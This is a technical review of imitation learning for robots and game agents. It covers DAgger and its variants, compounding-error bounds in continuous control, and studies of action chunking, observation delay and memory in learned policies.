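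However, the guarantee requires the expert's share, $\beta_i$, to approach zero on average as the number of rounds grows. After the expert acts even once, the run may go through states that the learned policy would not have reached alone. Over $T$ decisions, the chance that the expert acts at least once is $1-(1-\beta_i)^T$, which is more than 99.99% when $T = 1{,}000$ and $\beta_i = 0.01$.

### The guarantee and the error that remains

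The proof treats training as a repeated game. Take the simple version with $\beta_i = 0$, and write $\ell_i(\pi)$ for the average loss of policy $\pi$ on the states that $\hat\pi_i$ reaches. The loss that matters for $\hat\pi_i$ in use is $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$, its loss on its own states. The best policy in the sequence does at least as well as the average one, so

$$\min_i \ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \le \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N,\qquad \varepsilon_N = \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi).$$

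The term $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the single policy in the class that best fits the states from all $N$ rounds together. The term $\gamma_N$ is the regret, or how much worse the sequence of policies did on average than that single policy, which can be identified only after seeing all the data. Regret shrinks because each new round is a smaller share of the dataset and so changes the best fit less. By late rounds, the policy trained on everything so far does nearly as well on the next batch as it would have if trained on that batch too. Ross and colleagues prove this for strongly convex losses. Ridge regression, the kart's training method, meets this condition, but deep networks generally do not.

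Putting this error into the recovery-cost bound gives, after roughly $uT$ rounds with unlimited runs in each,

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for an amount that does not grow with $T$. With only a fixed number of runs per round, the theorem asks for a number of rounds proportional to $u^2T^2$. For a kart lap of 1,000 decisions this could mean millions of rounds, depending on the constant. The actual experiment needed 15, so the theorem is a poor guide to how much data the method uses.

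DAgger removes the mismatch between training states and the states the policy encounters when it runs, but it doesn't remove $\varepsilon_N$, the lowest error that any policy in the class can achieve on the aggregated data. Suppose a kart controller can detect that it is at an edge of the track but can't tell the left edge from the right. The expert steers right at the left edge and left at the right edge, so if the two are equally common, any policy in the class is wrong on half of the edge states. If edge states make up a tenth of the aggregated data, $\varepsilon_N$ is at least 0.05, and collecting more labels won't reduce it. If the expert rarely reaches an edge, a cloned policy in the same class could have an error near zero on the expert's laps and still fall off the track.

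A shortfall caused by a lack of look-ahead would also raise $\varepsilon_N$. Researchers can estimate $\varepsilon_N$ during training by measuring the best-fitting policy's error against the expert's labels on the aggregated data.

### Fifteen laps of corrections

The kart experiment compared DAgger with cloning and with SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), an earlier method from the 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell. SMILe begins with a driver that always takes the expert's action. In each round it trains a new policy on the states the current driver visits, and moves some probability from the expert to the new policy. The driver in round $n$ is

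$$\pi_n = \pi_{n-1} + \alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}(\hat\pi_n - \pi^*),$$

so the expert still chooses with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. At the end, SMILe drops the expert and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1. The result is a lottery among all the policies, with a new draw at every decision.

SMILe, DAgger and cloning all trained policies of the same form, a weighted sum of pixel colors with 1,425 weights and a constant. SMILe and DAgger each collected one lap per round, about 1,000 labeled images, for 20 rounds, while cloning received more laps driven by the person. Ross and colleagues counted falls per lap, and the game returned the kart to the middle of the track after each fall. The additional laps did not improve the cloned policy. SMILe's policy still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and did not fall at all after 15.

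Ross and colleagues attribute SMILe's falls partly to its random choice of policy at each step, which sometimes produces a bad action. The weights in the formula make that plausible. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value used in the experiment, the first policy, an ordinary clone trained on the person's own laps, still has about 11% of the probability after 20 rounds, while the newest has about 1.5%. At five decisions a second, the clone steers roughly once every two seconds. DAgger instead trains a new policy on all the data collected so far and discards the old policies.

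The kart result is strong evidence that cloning failed because of its training data. Both methods used the same number of images, the same policy class and the same amount of computation per decision. The class already included a linear rule that could stay on the track, but cloning did not find it because the data from the person's laps did not favor it over other rules. However, the experiment used a single track for both training and testing, and its turns required no decision whose effects appeared much later.

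### A planner as the teacher

Super Mario Bros. is a better test of whether the learner needs look-ahead, because there the expert was a planner that simulated the game's future. The learner used four linear classifiers. Their input covered the last four images, each divided into a grid of 22 by 22 cells around Mario, with 14 yes-or-no features per cell, such as types of ground and enemy. It also included Mario's last six actions and a few facts about his condition, for a total of 27,152 features.

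Each method collected 5,000 labeled decisions per round for 20 rounds. The test stages were new and randomly generated, averaging about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The score was how far Mario got before he died, ran out of time or finished. The cloned policy stopped improving even with more of the planner's demonstrations. DAgger and the other methods that trained on the learner's own runs eventually learned to free Mario when he was stuck against an obstacle, because those runs included examples of him getting stuck.

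DAgger's average distance was 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of the actions halved every round. Ross and colleagues suggest that occasional expert actions helped by freeing Mario when he got stuck, which kept the dataset from filling with copies of one situation. Reducing the expert's share by only a tenth per round slowed learning. The expert was still choosing about 14% of the actions in round 20, and the policy was still improving when the experiment ended.

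The distance of 3,030 is about 71% of an average stage, which is far for a policy that does not compare possible futures. The policy got this far on stages it had not seen before, which is direct evidence against the claim that learned reactions fail on any sequence absent from training. However, all the stages came from one generator, at a difficulty that Ross and colleagues call fairly easy for an average human player. They were mostly new arrangements of familiar gaps and enemies, which is close to a new sequence of familiar states, and the window around Mario probably showed most of what he needed to react to.

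The missing 29% may be because linear classifiers are too weak to reproduce the planner's choices, because the planner could see things that the learner could not, or because some passages require looking further ahead. The experiment did not vary these factors separately. *Deep AutoRally* used the same kind of teacher for a physical car driving at high speed. Its expert was model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead and executes the beginning of that plan. Training a neural network with DAgger on the expert's choices improved the car's performance on tasks with clear objectives.

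Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on handwriting recognition, where the learner reads a word from left to right and uses its guess for each letter when guessing the next. The gains were smaller. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right, one trained with the correct previous letter got 83.6%, and DAgger got 85.5%. Only 26 of the 154 inputs depended on the learner's earlier guesses. The other 128 were pixels, which those guesses couldn't change, so a mistake could mislead the learner about the next letter but couldn't lead it to unfamiliar images.

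### Costs instead of labels

DAgger's training loss counts all disagreements with the expert equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of driving near a cliff. After the car has gone over, the expert goes straight, which is very easy to copy. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately can therefore agree with the expert nearly all the time.

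AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), an alternative to DAgger, trains the policy on the costs that follow its actions instead of a count of its mistakes. The current policy runs until a random moment and then tries an action. The expert takes over for the rest of the attempt, and the algorithm records the total cost from the trial action onward. Training then favors actions with a low recorded cost. Suppose one policy steers slightly wide ten times a lap, at a cost of 1 each time, and another makes a single error with a cost of 500. DAgger favors the second policy because it makes fewer mistakes, while AggreVaTe favors the first because its total cost is lower.

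As the number of rounds grows, the guarantee approaches

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon_{\text{class}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ is how far the best policy in the class exceeds the lowest available cost, on average per decision. The recovery cost $u$ has disappeared from the formula. DAgger's bound charges every mistake at the price of the worst one, whereas $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ already includes what each mistake costs.

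This information is slow to collect. A lap of the kart track gives DAgger about 1,000 labels but gives AggreVaTe only one cost, for one action, because someone has to drive the rest of the lap to measure it. Foster and colleagues show that costs can still be worth collecting. They construct a task with two decisions and a complicated expert, where a learner that receives costs can match the expert after a number of attempts that doesn't depend on how complicated the expert is. Without costs, learners need more data as the expert gets more complicated. Costs recorded only along the expert's own runs don't help, so the benefit in this task comes from combining costs with states the learner reaches itself.

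The novelty argument is strongest for delayed consequences, because a policy that reacts only to the present observation seems unable to account for them. AggreVaTe supplies the costs of those consequences during training. A driver who learns that turning left at a certain fork led to a cost of 500 a few minutes later can turn right there from then on without imagining the cliff ahead. But AggreVaTe can't supply a cost for a kind of fork that training never included.

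### Letting a person take over

A planner can easily label 5,000 states, but a person doing step 4 of DAgger has to indicate what they would do at each moment while the car does something else, and moving the joystick doesn't change what they see next. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) suggests that people find this hard and give wrong labels as a result.

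Human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, lets a person decide when to correct the policy. The person watches the policy run, takes control when they see trouble coming, steers out of it and hands control back. Only the actions they took while in control go into the dataset. The person can now feel the results of their own steering, as in an ordinary demonstration. But the dataset no longer includes labels for every state the policy visits, such as those where the person lets a small error pass, so the proof above doesn't carry over directly.

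Other variants automate the decision to call the expert. Ai and colleagues mention SafeDAgger, in which a learned classifier predicts whether the policy can safely continue, and ThriftyDAgger, which uses estimates of novelty and risk. LazyDAgger reduces how often control switches between the policy and the expert.

### The same number of runs, with and without corrections

Ai and colleagues compared extra demonstrations with corrections on eight robot tasks. For each task, they trained a base policy and then improved it in two separate ways. One version added 100 demonstrations. The other added 100 runs in which the policy acted and an operator took over when needed. They collected these runs in four rounds of 25 and retrained the policy after each round. The robots included a single fixed arm and a two-armed machine on a mobile base, and the longest tasks took about two minutes. Each real-world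 figure below comes from 25 attempts, and each simulated one from 250.

| Task | Base policy | With 100 more demonstrations | With 100 corrected runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry picking (simulated) | 53.2% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Opening a fridge and picking up a radio (simulated) | 39.6% | 30.4% | 90.0% |
| Hanging a mug | 24% | 68% | 92% |
| Inserting a peg | 28% | 48% | 92% |
| Preparing breakfast bowls | 4% | 76% | 96% |
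| Boxing books | 12% | 52% | 92% |
| Making microwave popcorn | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Turning on a radio | 24% | 56% | 96% |
| Average | 25.6% | 58.3% | 93.9% |

The policies were neural networks that turn the current camera images into a short series of movements. Training changed their weights but not their design, so the gain required no added search at run time. More demonstrations of the original kind also helped, by 33 points on average, which is surprising given the kart result. In the six real tasks, the base policies may have had too few demonstrations to cover the normal course of the task. The two simulated tasks look more like the kart experiment, since extra demonstrations barely helped in one and hurt performance in the other.

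The number of runs was equal, but only the operators' actions from the corrected runs went into training, so the corrected policies probably learned from fewer new examples than the policies they were compared with. This makes their lead more impressive. But operators chose when to step in, so those examples also came from the hardest parts of each task. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of training on states the policy itself reached and concentrating on its failures. The researchers also did not measure the operators' total time, and an operator has to watch the whole run even if they take over for only a few seconds.

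In the simulated tasks, Ai and colleagues also trained on everything in the corrected runs, including the stretches where the policy had been in control. Success on the strawberry task was 10.8%, far below the base policy. The states in those stretches were on-policy, but the labels were the policy's own actions, including its mistakes, rather than the expert's. On the fridge task, the same approach gave 88%, close to the 90% from corrections alone, so the damage varies with the task or the kind of network.

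Retraining the policy between rounds of correction mattered less. A single batch of 100 corrected runs, all from the base policy, gave 89.2% on the strawberries and 80% on the fridge. Retraining every 25 runs raised these to 92.8% and 90%, although the fridge gain is within the variation between evaluation seeds. Correcting the base policy's mistakes was therefore enough to get most of the improvement over extra demonstrations.

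People can also watch a policy fail and then record new demonstrations from similar starting positions, which avoids switching control between the policy and a person during an attempt. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) argues that this may lose information about exactly when the correction was needed, and that the new demonstrations may differ from how the policy behaves. Because the expert starts from a good position and does well, the new data may still lack the states the policy reached midway through its failed attempt.

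### Costly labels, poor labels and no way back

Whether corrections justify the expert's effort depends on how that effort is counted. Foster and colleagues count a whole run as one unit, and by that measure no method of correction beats cloning on every task. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts labeled states instead, and proves that a version of DAgger in which the expert labels one state per round beats cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. By this count, a lap of 1,000 near-identical images from the middle of the track requires 1,000 labels, while one informative image from the edge requires one. In the paper's experiments on simulated control tasks, methods with corrections consistently did better than cloning as long as an interactive label cost only modestly more than an ordinary one.

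A policy can also need fewer labels as it improves. In the experiments by Ai and colleagues, operators spent 72% less time in control in the fourth round than in the first.

Poor human labels are a more serious objection. The 2016 comparison of sampling methods found that corrections could beat demonstrations for simple linear learners, but that the advantage could vanish for expressive learners such as deep networks, given enough data. This fits the theory for realizable experts, and *Deep AutoRally* also favors ordinary demonstrations for complex tasks with a human expert. Even so, the deep networks in the 2026 robot experiments benefited greatly from corrections. Perhaps 100 extra demonstrations are far from enough data for a household robot. It may also have helped that the operators took control of the robot instead of labeling its states.

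Taking control from the robot can itself cause problems. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, used robot hands with 20 controllable joints each. If the operator's fingers are open when the robot's are closed around a pen, the robot's hand jerks when the operator takes over. The recording then begins with the operator matching the robot's pose, and a policy trained on it would learn that as the recovery. Their system rewinds the robot by up to five seconds, shows the operator both poses, and blends the finger commands over two seconds.

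With 200 demonstrations per task and these corrections, the policies for picking up a marker, uncapping it and writing with it succeeded in 20 out of 20 attempts. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 86%. The tasks lasted only around 30 seconds, and most of the researchers work for the company that makes the hands.

Sometimes the expert has no good recovery to show. In Ross and Bagnell's example, a driver can take a short road with a cliff on either side or a longer, safe one. The expert takes the short road and never falls. AggreVaTe rates each action by how well the expert would do from then on, so it favors the short road even if no policy in the learner's class can drive it safely. It may then train a policy that eventually drives off the cliff, although another policy in the class could have reached the goal by the long road. The learner needs to know how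 well it would drive the short road itself, which no expert demonstration or correction can show.

Nobody could give a useful correction when the robot was rotating the marker in one hand. The robot has to keep the marker between moving fingers, and rewinding the fingers doesn't put the marker back where it was. Zhu and colleagues skipped DAgger for this task and went straight from demonstrations to reinforcement learning, in which the robot practiced and an operator only marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

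## Continuous control, exponential growth and action chunking

The robot hand that turned the marker has to set 20 joints at every decision, and a learned policy will set each of them slightly wrong. In such tasks, the policy matches the expert exactly so rarely that the quadratic bound is uninformative.

More data do not tighten the bound, as Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. Suppose the expert's action depends smoothly on a single number between 0 and 1, and the learner sees the exact action at $n$ random points. The learner can get within about $1/n$ of the right action elsewhere, but in the worst case the rate at which its action differs at all from the expert's stays at 1. Rounding the actions to a grid would make exact matches possible but introduce a small error that can also grow.

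### How a small deviation grows

Let $e_t$ be the distance between the state the learner is in at step $t$ and the state the expert would have been in. Suppose the learner adds a new error of $\varepsilon$ at every step, and whatever deviation already exists is multiplied by $L$. Then

$$e_{t+1} = L\,e_t + \varepsilon,\qquad e_0 = 0.$$

Applying this $T$ times gives $e_T = \varepsilon(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1})$, which equals $T\varepsilon$ if $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon(L^T-1)/(L-1)$ otherwise. If each step adds a new error of $\varepsilon = 1$ mm, the deviations $e_T$ are as follows.

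| Multiplier $L$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm | 10 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 50 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.05 | 12.6 mm | 209 mm | 2.6 m |
| 2 | 1 m | over a billion km | about $10^{24}$ km |

If $L$ is below 1, the deviation never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L)$, however long the task. If $L$ equals 1, the deviation grows in proportion to time, and its sum over the run is $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, the same quadratic growth as in the older theorems. If $L$ is above 1, the deviation grows exponentially. On a real robot, this growth ends when the robot hits something and the attempt fails.

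$L$ depends on the policy as well as on the machine. Suppose a cart's position follows $x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t$ and the policy's correction is $u_t = -k\,x_t$. Each step multiplies a deviation by $|1.2 - k|$. With $k = 1$, the deviation shrinks to a fifth of its size. With $k = -0.1$, the policy pushes slightly in the wrong direction and the deviation grows by 30%. If the expert always kept the cart at $x = 0$, every recorded action is zero, so a cloned policy could match the demonstrations perfectly with any $k$.

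### Stable machines that a good copy makes unstable

One might expect trouble only with machines that are hard to control. Control theorists call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance die out. Simchowitz and colleagues use a very strong version. For some constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$, any two runs with states $x_t, x'_t$ and actions $u_t, u'_t$ must satisfy

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^t\,\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\|.$$

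A difference in starting state, or in any one action, therefore fades exponentially. A machine is open-loop stable if differences fade this way when it executes a fixed list of actions, and closed-loop stable with a given policy if they fade this way when the policy chooses each action based on the current state.

Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which the machine is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the error on the expert's states that a good learner can reach with $n$ demonstrations. They consider learners restricted to policies whose average action varies smoothly with the current state and whose random noise, if any, is the same in every state. They prove that any such learner does worse than the expert on at least one of these tasks, by at least a constant times $1.05^T\varepsilon_n$,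 up to a ceiling, where $T$ is the number of decisions. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 131 for 100 decisions and about 17,000 for 200.

The result doesn't depend on how the learner uses the demonstrations. It covers methods that first infer the expert's objective and methods that are given the cost function.

The core of the proof is a pair of machines that look identical in the demonstrations. For one choice of its free parameter, each has a state of two numbers, $p$ and $q$, and two controls, $u$ and $v$:

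- machine A: $p' = 1.5p + 0.75q + u$ and $q' = -0.75p + v$;
- machine B: $p' = -0.875p + 0.75q + u$ and $q' = v$.

Both machines return to zero if no control is applied. In the relevant demonstrations $p$ is always 0, and the expert keeps it there by applying $u = -0.75q$. A learner that copies this has to guess how to react when $p$ is not 0, so its control is $u = a\,p - 0.75q$ for some guessed number $a$. The deviation in $p$ is then multiplied at every step by $1.5 + a$ on machine A and by $a - 0.875$ on machine B. The multipliers are 2.375 apart whatever $a$ is, so they cannot both lie between $-1$ and 1. The best compromise makes them 1.1875 and $-1.1875$, and a deviation of 1 mm then exceeds 5 m after 50 steps.

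Machine A becomes unstable because the learner copies the expert correctly. Without control input, a positive $p$ pushes $q$ down, and the lower $q$ pulls $p$ back. The expert's action cancels the effect of $q$ on $p$, so $q$ no longer pulls $p$ back. The expert makes up for this by responding to $p$ itself, but that response does not appear in the demonstrations. A learner that applied no control would be safe on both machines, but it would not be imitating the expert. In the full construction, the first deviation in $p$ comes from runs that start in other states, where the expert's action is too complicated to learn exactly.

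The result is worse if the machine is unstable on its own and only the expert's control keeps it steady. Some task then has an extra cost of at least a constant times $2^T\varepsilon_n$, again up to a ceiling, for every method that learns from demonstrations alone and every kind of policy, including policies with memory. At that rate, an error of one in a million reaches the order of 1 after 20 decisions, and halving the error delays this by only one decision. These worst-case tasks need states with many dimensions, about 61 for a horizon of 1,000. Ordinary robot tasks may be much easier.

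### Ways to avoid exponential growth

The learner could have identified which machine it had from a few demonstrations with $p$ away from 0. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the expert's control is stabilizing, the policies are smooth and the expert's states are spread out in every direction, the execution error of plain cloning grows only in proportion to $T$, apart from a term for the poorly covered edges of the data. The machine itself doesn't have to be stable. Adding random noise while the expert controls the machine can spread the states out in this way, which gives a theoretical reason to disturb demonstrations, as methods like DART do.

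A less simple policy can also escape the construction. Suppose a machine's state is a single number $x$ that follows $x' = \pm\rho x + u$, where $\rho > 1$ is known but the sign is not. Any smooth reaction to $x$ fails for one of the signs. But a policy can alternate between $u = -\rho x$ and $u = \rho x$. The deviation then grows by a factor of at most $2\rho$ before one of the two actions sets $x$ to exactly 0, where it stays. A policy with memory can instead work out the sign from how the machine responded to its first action.

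Knowing the machine's dynamics is a further way out, because the learner can then consider only policies that keep it stable. Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024), in *Stable-BC*, build this into training. They approximate a small deviation $z$ from a demonstrated state by $\dot z = Az$, where the matrix $A$ combines how the robot moves with how the policy reacts. Deviations shrink if every eigenvalue of $A$ has a negative real part, which is the continuous-time counterpart of $L < 1$. Their training loss is the usual imitation error plus a penalty for each eigenvalue $\sigma_i$ that breaks this rule:

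$$\sum_{(s,a)}\Big[\|a - \pi(s)\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i \max(0, \mathrm{Re}\,\sigma_i)\Big].$$

The designer usually knows how the robot's arm moves but not how its surroundings respond. The method then stabilizes the arm's part of $A$ and penalizes the policy for reacting strongly to the surroundings. This penalty conflicts with the task, since an air-hockey robot that ignored the puck would be very stable but couldn't play. The designer therefore has to choose weights that balance stability against the task.

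Ten people each taught a robot arm to hit a puck repeatedly against the far side of an air-hockey table. With 15, 60 or 120 seconds of one person's data, the stabilized policies made more hits in a row than policies trained by plain cloning. With all ten people's data pooled (1,200 seconds), the two did about equally well. On this task, then, the penalty helped the policies succeed only when data were scarce.

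### Acting for longer without looking

The remedy widely adopted in robotics is action chunking, in which the policy predicts several future actions from one observation and executes some or all of them before observing again. A robot may act on one observation for half a second or longer. The usual explanation for why this helps is that the policy makes fewer decisions, so errors have fewer chances to compound. For example, a task of 1,000 steps done in chunks of 10 requires only 100 decisions.

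Theory gives this some support. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) summarizes the 2025 work on chunking and exploratory data collection as showing that chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the machine is stable on its own and the chunks are long enough. Machines that naturally recover more slowly need longer chunks.

Machine A illustrates both conditions. While the policy executes a fixed list of actions, it can't make a deviation worse by reacting to it. Without feedback, a 1 mm deviation in $p$ grows to 1.7 mm after two steps, then shrinks to 0.9 mm after eight and 0.07 mm after 20. A long enough chunk therefore removes nearly all of the error, but a two-step chunk would end when the error is largest.

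In simulations of their difficult stable machine, Simchowitz and colleagues found that policies cloned with a squared-error loss drifted further as training went on, even as their error on held-out demonstrations fell. Diffusion policies, which produce actions by refining random noise in several passes, drifted less, and less still when they executed actions in chunks of four or eight. Random actions scored better than every learned policy because the score measured only drift, which the machine corrects on its own.

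### Old observations in place of fewer decisions

Action chunking makes a policy decide less often and base most of its actions on an old observation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* separates these two effects by comparing a chunked policy with a delayed policy, which makes a new decision at every step but bases it on what the robot saw several steps earlier. If chunking works by reducing the number of decisions, the delay alone should not improve performance.

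They trained diffusion policies on two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, Robomimic and Libero, using 50 human demonstrations per task for Libero. The table gives success rates at the best chunk length or delay they found.

| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay | Several networks, with chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
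| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% | 90.6% |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 88.3% |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% | 41.5% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% | 87.6% |

On Libero-90, a collection of 90 tasks, the delayed policy did better than the chunked one while making as many decisions as the policy that acts one step at a time. The gain there therefore did not require making fewer decisions.

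The paper's theorem shows how an old observation can help. It assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, that the next state changes by no more than the combined change in state and action, and that each predicted action changes by no more than the observed state does. It also assumes that the policy's predictions over the whole chunk are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's actions, on average over the expert's states. The recursion for a policy that acts one step at a time then has $L = 2$, because the old deviation carries over and the policy's reaction can add an equal amount.

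Now let the policy act for $k$ steps on one observation, made when the deviation was $e$. Each of the $k$ actions can add at most $e + \varepsilon$, so the deviation at the end is at most $(k+1)e + k\varepsilon$. There are $T/k$ such blocks, and the paper proves that the shortfall in reward is at most of the order of

$$(k+1)^{T/k}\,\varepsilon.$$

The same bound holds for a delayed policy. For $T = 100$, the factor is about $10^{30}$ with $k = 1$, about $2.6 \times 10^{10}$ with $k = 10$, and 2,601 with $k = 50$. If $k$ is a fixed fraction of $T$, growth is polynomial. These are worst cases. The paper notes that growth is only quadratic for robots whose actions are target positions they reach almost exactly.

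An older observation comes from before the robot had drifted as far, so it looks more like the expert's data. But it helps only if it still predicts the right action. In the Libero demonstrations, the image from ten steps earlier predicted the action better than any other, including the current one. People react late and pause. One person opening a drawer stopped at the handle for several steps before pulling, and a single image of a hand on a handle doesn't show how long it has been there.

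On Robomimic, the fixed delay recovered only part of the gain. The paper attributes the rest to implicit ensembling. A policy trained on chunks learns to predict each action from the current image, from the previous one and so on, so one network contains several different predictors, and a group of predictors often generalizes better than its members. To test this, the researchers drew a new delay at random for every step. This nearly matched chunking on Tool Hang, where a fixed delay did much worse.

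The result supports using many delays but leaves the mechanism somewhat unclear. Averaging, the standard way to combine predictors, gave only 42.2% on Tool Hang, against 71.8% for the random choice. Training several separate networks helped most, especially on Transport.

The pattern held on a real robot arm that put a carrot in a bowl, took bread out of a toaster and put sushi in a cup, with 50 attempts per policy and task. Policies with fixed delays did better than policies that acted one step at a time but generally worse than those that used chunks. Policies with random delays did as well as chunking or better. These results were all at 15 to 20 decisions per second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies matched chunking only when they executed short runs of about five actions in order.

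### Pauses, memory and a test with corrections

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, studied the expert's use of memory by training policies on different experts. Their diffusion policies saw only the two latest images and always predicted 15 actions, but the researchers varied how many the policies executed before the next observation, from 1 to 15. Policies trained on human demonstrations in four simulated tasks did best with an intermediate number. When the demonstrations came from a scripted expert that used only what the policy could see, observing after every action worked best. In the furniture task, where a robot attaches a leg to a table, adding hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script made it useful again to execute more actions between observations.

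The robots' failures fit this explanation. When a policy received a new observation after every action, the robot would line up the table leg over and over without inserting it. Each repetition resembled something the expert had done, and two images were not enough to show that the robot had already lined up the leg.

Zeng and colleagues then used corrections to test the compounding explanation. If executing many actions between observations helps by limiting compounding, teaching the policy to recover should remove much of that advantage, and the best execution length (the number of actions per observation) should fall toward one. They ran three rounds of human-gated DAgger on the furniture task, with 40 corrections per round, separately for five execution lengths. The corrections fixed missed insertions and faulty screwing. For the policies trained on the scripted expert without memory,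 the best execution length moved slightly toward one. For those trained on the expert with hidden pauses, it didn't noticeably move, and the endless aligning continued.

This is a weaker test of compounding than it may seem, because the corrections for the second group had the same hidden pauses and may have reinforced the problem. It also covers only one simulated task. But it shows a kind of failure that labeling the policy's own states doesn't fix. The robot's images were familiar and the data included the expert's responses to them, but the policy lacked the information that determined which response was right.

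The best number of actions per observation also depended on the amount of data. With 100 demonstrations, even the policies trained on the memoryless expert did best with four actions per observation, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to compounding errors. With 200 or more, this preference disappeared. The 2025 work on chunking had found that executing many actions without a new observation helped with a memoryless expert on Tool Hang. Zeng and colleagues suspect that its training set was too small, or that discarding the expert's many failed runs had made the remaining behavior depend on the past.

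Giving the policy more memory reduced the need to execute several actions without a new observation. With 16 or 20 images instead of two, policies for the furniture task did best when they executed only one or two actions before observing again. On two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag, the success rates over 20 attempts each were as follows.

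| Images in memory | Pill, 2 actions per look | Pill, 8 actions per look | Bag, 2 actions per look | Bag, 8 actions per look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

With 20 attempts, a result of 90% is compatible with a true rate from 70% to 97%. The best long-memory policies therefore have no clear lead over the best short-memory ones, but in both tasks the better execution length fell from eight actions with short memory to two with long memory.

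### Measuring what happens to an error

The theorems assume a value for how fast errors grow or shrink. Goyal, an independent researcher, measured this rate on twelve simulated tasks. At thousands of states per task, he changed one action by about the size of a trained policy's typical error and tracked how far the robot then moved from its undisturbed path. He did this both with the remaining actions played out unchanged and with the policy receiving a new observation at every step. He called a state stable if the deviation shrank fast enough to at least halve over the measurement window, and unstable if it grew fast enough to at least double, provided that the direction of change was statistically clear.

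With fixed actions and a window of 24 steps, at most 5.5% of states were stable in any set of measurements, 3–31% were unstable, and the rest were neither. With a window of eight steps, the unstable share rose to 40–85%, while the stable share hardly changed. Most of the growth came in the first few steps, after which the deviation leveled off. So a single multiplier $L$ describes these tasks poorly, and a short chunk may end while the error is still growing. At the median rates, the deviation grew by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.9 over the full 24 steps, far less than if it had doubled at every step.

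Letting the policy react to new observations didn't reliably help. Only 3 to 88 states per task were stable when it could react, while hundreds were not. Where an error grew under fixed actions, the policy's reactions often stopped the clear growth but almost never made the error shrink. Goyal concludes that standard imitation does not reliably teach recovery, and recommends training on disturbed states together with the actions that correct them.

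That conclusion fits the robot experiments with corrections, but the measurements alone don't show that these policies were failing. A robot can end up two centimeters left of its undisturbed path and still pick up the cup. The study did not measure how the labels relate to success, and it disturbed only one action at a time.

### Where the three studies agree and differ

All three results count against the simple explanation that chunking works only because it reduces the number of decisions. In the delay experiments, much of the gain appeared without any reduction in decisions, and in the memory experiments, the advantage of long blind runs disappeared. Goyal's measurements are evidence against the condition that the supporting theory relies on, since the machines rarely absorbed an error during a chunk.

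The two August studies also agree that short-memory policies struggle to copy people who act partly on what happened earlier. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* reports that policies given a full history usually perform very poorly, and suggests that they need more data than is available, but Zeng and colleagues got their best results from full-history policies. The amount of data may explain much of this difference, because the Libero and real-robot policies in the first study had 50 demonstrations per task, while most of those in the second had at least 200. Compounding also seems to matter more when data are scarce, so the studies may be describing the same trend at different amounts of data.

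Zeng and colleagues found that looking frequently helps even in slow, predictable tasks, but Goyal found that looking again rarely shrinks an error. These findings can both be true because a policy that sees where a cup is now can adjust its grip without returning to its original path, which would not count as recovery under Goyal's measure.

### Remedies that do not compare futures

Acting on older information often reduced these failures, though it should have made them worse if they came from a lack of look-ahead. A predicted chunk resembles a plan, but the policy produces only one and executes it without predicting its consequences or comparing it with alternatives. A delayed policy doesn't even use the latest image. Stability training changes how strongly the policy reacts to a deviation, and a longer memory lets it track how long it has been pausing. None of these remedies requires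 the policy to compare alternatives, although no study examined the networks' internals to rule out that it does.

The theorem about unstable machines covers every rule that turns past observations into an action, so it also applies to policies that search, including a planner whose model of possible futures comes from the same narrow demonstrations. A planner with a correct model could succeed, but a learner with such a model can also use it during training to find a reactive policy that keeps the machine stable, if one exists.

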